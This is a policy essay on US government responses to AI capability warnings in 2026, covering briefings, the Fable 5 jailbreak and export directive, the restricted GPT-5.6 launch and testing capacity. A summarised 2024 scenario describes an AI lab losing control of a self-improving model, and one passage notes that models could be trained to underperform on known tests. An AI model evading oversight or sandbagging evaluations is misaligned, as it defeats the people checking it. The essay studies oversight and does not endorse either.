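Recent discoveries about cryptography show how little outsiders can learn about the timing of such warnings. On 3 December, officials and AI companies repeated the government's assessment that discoveries by the companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic security, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). So officials had received enough information to form a view, but the White House statement doesn't say when the companies first told them, and there is no victim whose records could show the date. Whoever runs an emergency channel could log when the developer made each finding and when the warning arrived, and publish the delays once a year without naming the capabilities.

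## Briefings and early access in 2026: what officials did once they were told

US officials learned of powerful new AI capabilities at least four times in 2026 through briefings, early access or private warnings. No federal law required the developers to tell them. The measures that followed ranged from an executive order that imposed no restrictions to an export ban that took effect the evening Anthropic received it.

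### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Dario Amodei went to Washington in April to warn officials about Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's staff had by then been using for at least five weeks. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained on a podcast that Amodei "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" and "got everyone really worried". According to Gorge News Center, which reported the remarks, Sacks also conceded that there was "some truth to it", because the model did have advanced cyber capabilities.

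Next, on Thursday 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. The Turkish outlet A News, relaying an Axios report, described these as among the first briefings that lawmakers had received from the companies on the cyber threats from their new models. OpenAI was releasing its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. A committee aide said the sessions dealt mainly with critical infrastructure security. They also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial" scale.

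The aide described the topics but not the evidence the companies showed. Because the sessions were separate, the staff could at least ask each company about the other's claims. But the committee can't restrict a model, and its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, responded by praising partnerships between industry and government.

Intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic through its Project Glasswing to test Mythos on sensitive government computer systems. Senator Mark Warner revealed the testing at a hearing on 11 June, where he claimed that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. A US official later told AP that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

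The difference between the two accounts matters because a list of weaknesses gives defenders something to repair, while a successful break-in means the model can also get past any other defences in its way. Even the official's version would have alarmed the people responsible for secret networks, who no longer had to rely on Anthropic's description of its own model.

### The executive order on "covered frontier models"

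Anthropic says it worked with officials on their response for about ten weeks up to the end of June, which puts the start around 21 April. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but pulled back, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

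The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a process with three parts:

- Developers could ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified set of tests of cyber capability.
- Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
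- Developers and the government could choose together which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order's text counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though news reports usually count them back from the later public release. The difference would have been large for Mythos Preview, which never had a general release. If Anthropic's partners received the model when the company announced it on 7 April, a full 30 days of access would have begun on 8 March. The order also allows developers to come forward while a model is still in development, before most state reporting rules would apply to them.

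However, the developer has to start the process, and "up to 30 days" could mean two days. The order also preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later. Before then, companies might have read the order's refusal to authorise compulsory licensing as a promise that the government would not block a release.

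### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

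Officials therefore had early access before the launch went ahead. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, citing Wired, reports that officials claimed to have tried to get the release paused, but Anthropic disputed this.

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government, and Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

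Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. After seeing a report that it believed had prompted the order, Anthropic argued that the same abilities were widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

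Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government imposed controls, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Talks on Monday 15 June ended without agreement.

More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, then asked the government to withdraw the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that removing them would hurt defenders while America's adversaries advanced. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

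The experts' letter is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's own claims. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model" and better than all but the most skilled people. An official who believed that would reasonably worry about any trick that might bring out those abilities in Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Anthropic replied that Amazon's method hadn't done so. When it reran the tasks on older and weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code.

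Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI judged even the old safeguards that way, its view seems at odds with the directive, though the description comes from Anthropic.

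The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" (*Fable's Return and Fallout*), and the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

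Under the truce, Anthropic made a commitment close to a notification promise. It agreed to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's testers. It also agreed to notify officials "quickly" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. This partly replaces the promise to notify the government that seems to have disappeared from Anthropic's policy in February. It is broader than the executive order, because biology is also relevant to national security. But Anthropic decides which models qualify, and "quickly" sets no specific deadline.

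The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each one on:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's technique shows why the scores need careful weighting. By Anthropic's account, it would rate low on the first two criteria, since weaker models could do the same narrow tasks. But Anthropic also said the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Almost anybody could think of that, so it might rate high on ease of discovery. A simple average would make a harmless technique look moderately serious. It seems better to require a minimum score on the first criterion, so that a jailbreak that adds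 nothing to existing tools can't trigger an emergency, however easy it is to find.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been briefing the government about its next model, GPT-5.6, since about late May. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports a month of previews, including meetings between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the White House in early June. A source told Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that officials could see for themselves what the model could do and that both they and OpenAI considered it "on par" with Mythos.

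On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told his staff that the government had asked for a limited release, and he discussed the model with Lutnick the same day. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

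OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on Friday 26 June to about 20 partners, and the government approved each of them. The company had expected to stagger the launch but not to face limits this strict. It judged that Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold. But it acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

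OpenAI's decision to limit the launch may not have been fully voluntary. The company presented it as a response to a request, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the order Anthropic received. But the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Because the same administration had shut down a competitor's models with a letter two weeks earlier, OpenAI could hardly have treated its request as an ordinary suggestion.

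Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from defenders and foreign partners. Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." The White House said only that it was working with the laboratories on "shared approaches".

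Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. If government testers found a new problem in those 13 days, it wasn't serious enough to stop the release. The delay may still have helped the approved partners find and fix flaws, but only about 20 organisations had that chance.

### A testing framework nobody can read

The agencies' 60 days to design the voluntary process ended on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was final. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that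 the framework was still unpublished.

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which American systems the testers worry about. But the White House could publish the procedure, including who decides, how long a review lasts, what evidence a company receives and how it can challenge a decision, without revealing any test questions. Because the procedure is unpublished, outsiders can't judge whether officials followed their own rules when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

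Secrecy also limits what other developers can learn about the process. The companies that helped design it presumably know what to send and when, but a newer company with a surprisingly capable model would have to ask the government that had switched off Fable 5.

### America first, then Britain

Until the autumn, British and American testers could examine a new model in the same period, as they did with Fable 5. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies".

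Suppose a developer wants to send a model to its first partners on 1 December and gives American testers access on 1 November. If British testers can start the same day, both have 30 days. If British testers must wait until the American review ends, a 20-day review leaves them 10 days. A 30-day review leaves them none unless the developer delays its launch.

The American government understandably wants to go first. A model may find flaws in American military networks, and officials would rather repair them before a foreign government, even a close ally, hears about them. Granting the request might also spare developers from having to answer two governments at once. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so British officials need time to prepare too. Two independent teams may also catch what one misses. The agencies could protect American secrets by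 withholding only the few tests that involve them and letting the British begin everything else on the first day.

### A private warning about encryption

In the most recent case, which did not involve a launch, the NSA disclosed on 2 December that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. A US official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning did not concern the theoretical results Anthropic had published earlier that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't name the companies.

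The NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several older methods, some of which secure ordinary websites too (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies then endorsed the advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that "we were briefed on something" and called it "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

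The urgency makes sense even though the government saw no immediate, widespread threat. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. New encryption can't protect what they have already copied, so each month of delay exposes more data. American and British officials had been aiming to finish the switch to new encryption by the start of 2031.

The government may also have acted on the research itself. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography, and to confine any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. If the report is right, officials intervened at a much earlier stage than they did with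 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, before there was any product to restrict. They would also have ensured that the NSA, whose job includes reading foreign communications, heard about new code-breaking methods first.

### Days from briefing to measure

The table counts calendar days. Several of the starting dates are approximate because the companies and the government have not published exact ones.

| Case | When officials knew | Government measure | Days to the measure | End of the measure | Days it lasted |
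|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April; public announcement on 7 April | Executive order, 2 June | 56 from the announcement | Nothing to lift, since the order restricted no model | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Testing in the weeks before 9 June; Amazon's report by 12 June | Export controls, 12 June | 3 from the launch | 30 June | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 | From about 26 May | Request to limit the launch, by 24 June | About 29 | 9 July | 15 from 24 June |
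| Encryption weaknesses | Unclear | Public guidance, 2 December; reported request to pause research some weeks earlier | Unclear | No end announced | Unclear |

These figures make the government's response look faster, because most of them start when officials were told. For safety, response time should be counted from the developer's first evidence of the capability. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview on 24 February, 98 days before the executive order and 160 days before the White House called its testing framework final, and a competitor could train a similar model in that time.

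The delay with GPT-5.6 was of a different kind. Officials had early access to the model for about a month but asked for restrictions only in the last days before launch. The planned release may have forced a decision that the briefings had not, or the Fable 5 affair in mid-June may have changed what officials were willing to ask for, or both. Either way, early access gave OpenAI very little warning of what the government would want.

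### Did officials act quickly or just improvise?

The more favourable reading is that the system roughly worked without any law. Officials were slow to act in April but had become quick by June. They stopped a model three days after its launch when a credible company reported a weakness in its safeguards, and they limited the next comparable model before its public release. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. Anthropic came out of the dispute with a stronger classifier, a team watching for jailbreaks around the clock and a promise of earlier access. None of this would have happened in 2026 if the government had waited for a statute.

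Critics thought the government was using its power arbitrarily. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, told CNN that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", though he agreed in principle that the government should recall dangerous AI models. When the Commerce Department issued its directive, the NSA had not yet finished the tests that were supposed to identify dangerous models. Commerce sent the order to Anthropic, while the White House sent the request to OpenAI, and companies were unsure who was in charge. Anthropic was also in a lawsuit with the government after the Pentagon had labelled it a national security risk, so it was easy to suspect that the government had other motives for the directive.

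Officials could act within days, and arbitrarily, because they didn't have to meet any published standard of evidence. Judging by the Fable 5 case, a modest standard would probably have delayed them very little. The most important check was whether weaker models could do what Amazon had shown. Anthropic reported a result for GPT-5.5 on the evening of the directive. CAISI had access to many of the same models and could probably have done the comparison over a weekend, while Anthropic restricted the one behaviour in dispute.

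The evidence against the directive is strong but incomplete. Most of the detailed testing comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and the experts who supported the company included heavy users of such models. The government has not published its technical case and may have known something it couldn't share. Officials had recently seen a related model find weaknesses in some of the country's most secure systems, and might have judged that even a small chance of exposing those abilities justified a pause. That would be a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days, but it is much less convincing for one of 18 days, in which they could have tested the claim many times.

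The evidence for limiting GPT-5.6 was stronger, since the developer and the government agreed about how capable it was. But officials could have set conditions that any customer might meet, such as verified identity and monitored use, instead of approving customers one at a time. A hospital network outside the first 20 customers had no way to learn why it was excluded.

### What a briefing can do that a report can't

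An official can learn from a written notice that a model found 40 vulnerabilities in an afternoon. In a briefing, the official can also watch the model find one, ask what happened on the failed attempts, and see whether the engineers hesitate before answering. In a classified room, an intelligence officer can ask whether the model would work against a particular kind of network without putting the question in a document that might leak.

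Demonstrations can also persuade people who would not finish a report. In the same week as the April sessions, members of the House committee saw a demonstration of jailbroken models helping to plan school shootings and bombings. Representative August Pfluger afterward called it "very scary" and said that the technology needed guardrails. The members learned in a few minutes that the danger was real, but probably not how often the jailbreaks worked or how much of the same advice a determined person could find elsewhere.

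The developer's choice of evidence matters most here. A company can make its model look dangerous by showing it without safeguards, or safe by showing it with them. It can also choose a target that the model handles well, or describe the same skill as either finding flaws or attacking systems. Officials judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to be about equally capable, but Amodei's visit emphasized danger, to explain why Anthropic had withheld its model, while OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 emphasized safety, to explain why it wanted to release its own. Both descriptions may have been honest.

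Sacks's complaint could make future briefings less frank. If officials blame the company that warns them for the alarm that follows, the next company will choose gentler words or a later date. Yet he has half a point, because a vivid warning from the company that built the model also advertises the product. Officials can deal with both problems by asking every developer for the same things:

- the same task performed by an older model and by a competitor's public model;
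- the number of attempts, including the failures, and the time and money spent;
- results with and without safeguards;
- a chance for government testers to repeat the demonstration on a target they choose.

Amazon's demonstration looked serious on its own but ordinary compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, so the first item on that list might have prevented the dispute.

A briefing also needs a written record, because accounts can change as people repeat them. "Found vulnerabilities" may have become "broke into" between the test of Mythos on government systems and Senator Warner's remarks. A one-page record, agreed by the testers and kept with the classified results, would let officials who hear the story later check which version is right.

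## Whether officials could absorb a warning and act within weeks

Response time runs from a developer's first evidence of a capability to the moment a government measure takes effect. In 2026 officials acted between three days and eight weeks after a model's launch or announcement, but the developers had known about those models for longer. Whether the whole process could fit into a few weeks depends on how quickly the developer detects and reports the capability, government testers check the claim, an official decides what to do, and somebody carries out the decision.

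### Where the time goes

Suppose two governments face the same danger from an unreleased model. One has set short deadlines and rehearsed its response, while the other relies on quarterly summaries and improvises. The day counts below are rough assumptions.

| Stage | What limits it | Prepared | Improvising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | How often the developer tests, and whether anyone reads the results | 3 days | 30 days |
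| Reporting | The legal deadline and the caution of company lawyers | 3 days | 45 days |
| Technical checking | The testers' numbers, clearances and access to the model | 7 days | 30 days |
| Decision | Who has the authority, and how much evidence they want | 2 days | 30 days |
| Implementation | The kind of measure | 1 day | 14 days |
| Total | | 16 days | 149 days |

Detection depends almost entirely on the developer. In August, OpenAI concluded only a few days after Astra's test results that it could not rule out the Critical level. A company that rarely tests or doesn't read its logs could take months.

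Reporting is the easiest stage to shorten. A finding made at a random point in the quarter waits about 45 days on average for the next quarterly summary. A 72-hour deadline would cut that wait to three days at most, with almost no extra work.

How long it takes to check a warning depends on the danger. If a developer reports that its model can break into well-defended servers, testers can set up a server and watch the model try. Laboratory studies of whether a model helps amateurs with biology take far longer. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The seven days in the table are therefore realistic only for a cyber warning.

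An official can sign an order in minutes, so most of the time spent on a decision goes to agreeing who should sign it and what evidence is needed. The time needed to carry out a decision varies even more. Anthropic switched off two models the evening it received the June directive, but hospitals can take months to install an urgent software fix. The table includes time for restricting a model and sending warnings, but not for repairs.

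Some of these stages can overlap. The developer can tighten security around the weights on the first day, before any tester has confirmed the finding, and officials can ask water companies to keep engineers available for the following weekend.

### What a delay costs

AI researchers often measure progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, it grows during a delay by a factor of 2^(delay in months ÷ 4). The last column shows the growth if AI sped up its own development enough to double this length every two months.

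| Delay | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 30 days | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| A quarter | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 149 days | 2.3 | 5.5 |

If the best model could do ten-hour tasks when its developer found the danger, the best model 15 days later could do tasks of about 11 hours. The figure would be about 17 hours after three months and about 23 hours after 149 days. By this measure a two-week delay matters little, but after a five-month delay officials would be making rules for a model much less capable than the newest ones.

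The calculation is limited because the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into more danger. A small improvement may be enough to get a model past the one step at which amateur weapon-makers usually fail. Also, while officials deliberate, the number of other developers with a similar model grows, but the model in the warning doesn't improve.

The events of 2026 give one estimate of how long a second company takes to catch up. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. About 91 days later, OpenAI was briefing the government on GPT-5.6, which officials and OpenAI reportedly considered equally capable. OpenAI probably had a working version before the briefings began, so the true gap was likely shorter. The prepared government would have acted about 75 days before OpenAI caught up, and the improvising government 58 days after, when an order covering only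 Anthropic would have achieved little.

Estimates for open-weight models are less precise. Barnett's range for efficiency gains implies that a developer with half the computing power could train an equivalent model two to eight months later, assuming it learns the same techniques, which it may not. Forescout's tests suggest that open models are close behind on some cyber skills, though perhaps not at Mythos's level. A measure that depends on keeping a capability scarce therefore has perhaps three months before a competitor has it too, and somewhat longer before anyone can download it.

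### Deadlines that nobody can see

An average rate of growth can also hide sudden changes that governments may be unable to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He thinks governments could recover from some of them, such as heavy lobbying by AI companies, but that training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

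His reasons are mostly practical. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Normal training leaves many copies on different machines, and there is no reliable way to prove to another government that a developer has deleted them all.

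An official who receives a warning needs to act before the model's weights could leave the developer's control. Even the 16-day response is too slow if the company plans to publish the weights within a week, but a 60-day response may be enough if the company guards them well and has no release date. In their first call to the developer, officials should therefore ask who can access the weights and what the company plans to do with them.

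Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because nobody knows in advance what level of capability or spread of hardware will be the point of no return. This is a good argument for cheap preparation, such as tracking chips and making companies report capabilities, which is mostly what he recommends. It is less helpful for deciding which warning to act on. If the point of no return can never be identified in advance, the argument applies equally to every new model, and officials still need some evidence to distinguish between models.

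### Three emergencies imagined in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical emergencies and covers whether the US government would notice each one in time and how it could respond.

In the first scenario, a company uses its newest model to automate much of its AI research. The previous model had made that research two to three times as fast, and early estimates put the new one at ten times. The safety team asks for a slower pace, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful competitor might get there first. The model proposes security measures that the researchers can't fully check, and they gradually lose track of its experiments. Within days or months it far surpasses the best human scientists, and the company loses control of it. Some employees would have warned the government, but they didn't know whom to contact or what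 officials would take seriously.

In the second, the developer of a similar model does stop to work on safeguards. A foreign government then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues without the safeguards.

In the third scenario, a company that thinks the risks are exaggerated publishes the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, but a few months later someone finds a cheap way around the refusals.

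For theft and publication, Wasil and colleagues focus on prevention, because nobody can recall weights once they have spread. For the runaway research project, they recommend three steps within 48 hours: halt further development of the model, secure its weights, and bring together experts on AI and national security. They thought a government facing an emergency might have only "days or weeks" to respond effectively.

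They then looked for gaps at three points:

- Detection: Executive Order 14110 made companies report the results of formal safety tests. If an engineer noticed an alarming ability during ordinary work, the company didn't have to tell anyone.
- Escalation: a junior official who received a warning might not know where to send it. A senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security.
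- Response: officials had only recently begun to think about many of these dangers, and would have few options left if the weights leaked.

The scenarios are meant to be plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely they are, and it calls its detailed story of an AI takeover unlikely as written. Still, the start of the first scenario now looks similar to real developments. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is close to the two-to-threefold speed-up at the imagined company before its crisis.

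The paper made ten proposals, and the government, companies and researchers have since acted on several of them.

| Proposal in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | No US law requires them |
| A hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats | The White House task force is working on a reporting system |
| Inspectors based inside the companies | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to host private evaluators, and a House proposal would send government ones |
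| An AI emergency preparedness office | The task force comes closest, but Congress has not made it permanent |
| More expertise and awareness | Congress and the intelligence agencies have had briefings and tests |
| Response plans with set triggers | The testing framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell |
| Regular drills | Federal officials held a first exercise in June 2024, and companies and researchers run their own |
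| Protection of model weights | Developers mostly set their own standards |
| Clear duties for each agency | Commerce, the NSA and the White House share the work, and their roles keep changing |
| International coordination | The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents |

Awareness has probably improved the most. In 2024 the worry was that a senior official would fail to see the danger. By June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff were personally pressing the Commerce Department over Anthropic's models. But the escalation gap remained in a different form. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

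### Who would check the claim

CAISI, which the administration renamed CAISSI in the autumn, has a small budget for its task. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that the agency received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year federal loan.

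Transformer also reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares the British budget with the $10 million alone and finds it about eight times as large. The British institute has $80 million to $90 million a year, though most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

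If an experienced tester costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 20 of them and leaves nothing for equipment. The bill to give CAISI a basis in law would raise its funding to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the July hearing that CAISI could use more money, and said the people it needs can easily earn more at private companies.

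CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is one or two a month since the Biden administration set it up. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see the underlying abilities. The interagency TRAINS Taskforce brings in national security specialists, and CAISI's agreements with companies allow testing on classified systems.

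UK AISI's work is more visible than CAISI's. Transformer notes that the published accounts of GPT-5.6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since its findings may be secret and in June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments. But publication would help in an emergency, because officials who have read a tester's earlier reports know how far to trust a new one.

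Neither institute can check a warning faster than the developer provides access. President Trump's executive order allows up to 30 days for testing, but three testers could do a useful first check in five. They might spend two days repeating the developer's most worrying result, one day trying the same tasks on older models, and two days on targets they chose themselves. That would be enough to tell an official whether the result was real and new. A full study of the safeguards could follow while temporary restrictions were in place.

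Clearances are harder to speed up. A tester who can't read intelligence reports can't judge whether a model would help a particular foreign weapons programme. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that CAISI does not yet have usable arrangements for clearing its staff to see such material, or for other agencies to feed secret data into its tests. A contract that permits testing on classified systems doesn't provide those arrangements.

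The same problem affects CISA, which would have to help defend networks after a cyber warning. In *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September that the agency was rebuilding after staff cuts the year before. Staff whom a government starts hiring only when a warning arrives will come too late to help.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The administration removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute has since run both. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, partly because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could shorten the decision stage by putting people who understand the tests near those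 who decide, but it could also lengthen the checking stage by taking three senior people from a very small office. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that political pressure could change or mute the centre's findings.

### When the tester runs out of time

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed eventually requiring CAISI to test the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

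Khan points out that such a requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI can keep up. Suppose CAISI has three teams that each need three weeks per model, and six developers submit models on the same day. The first three results arrive on day 21 and the other three on day 42. With a 30-day deadline, three developers could release their models before CAISI had finished. The requirement would be weakest when several powerful models appeared at once, which is when officials would most want the results.

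OpenAI has a reasonable case for the deadline. Without one, an underfunded office could hold up a harmless product for months, and a hostile administration could do the same on purpose. Companies also improve models through frequent small releases, which long reviews would discourage. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI is late, which seems a fair compromise. In the example, two more weeks would be enough for all six tests.

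More money would help only if CAISI could spend it on skilled staff and secure facilities, which cost more than computing and take longer to arrange. Khan expects computing to be a fairly small cost because testers run models rather than train them. CAISI would also need to keep some testers free for urgent warnings about internal models, which pre-release tests don't cover.

### What an official could do on the first day

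A federal official who receives a credible warning already has several lawful options:

- ask the developer to delay or limit a release, or to pause internal use;
- test the model with the developer's agreement;
- warn other agencies, network operators and the companies that maintain vulnerable software;
- brief Congress and allied governments;
- ask the Commerce Department to restrict foreign nationals' access through export controls.

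Most of these depend on the developer's cooperation or leave the model untouched. Export controls are the exception, and officials used them in June, but Congress wrote them to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor fit if the danger comes from American staff using a model inside an American company. No federal statute written for AI lets officials stop that use, so they would probably begin by asking the developer to halt further development, the first step that Wasil and colleagues recommend.

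A request can still work quickly, as it did with GPT-5.6 in June, but a developer that believed it was close to a decisive lead might be less willing to agree.

### What the rehearsals found

Federal officials held their first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia responding to an imagined cyberattack involving an AI system. They practised sharing information and working together, and CISA planned to use the results in a guide to handling such incidents. The exercise started from an incident, so it didn't test whether officials could act on evidence of a capability alone.

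*Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, from the research organisation RAND, describes hundreds of simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Players usually act as government advisers and have to recommend a response to an unfolding crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise about the development of AGI, a situation close to that of a capability warning. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive measures, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A real group of advisers might therefore spend its first meeting arguing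 about how urgent the matter was.

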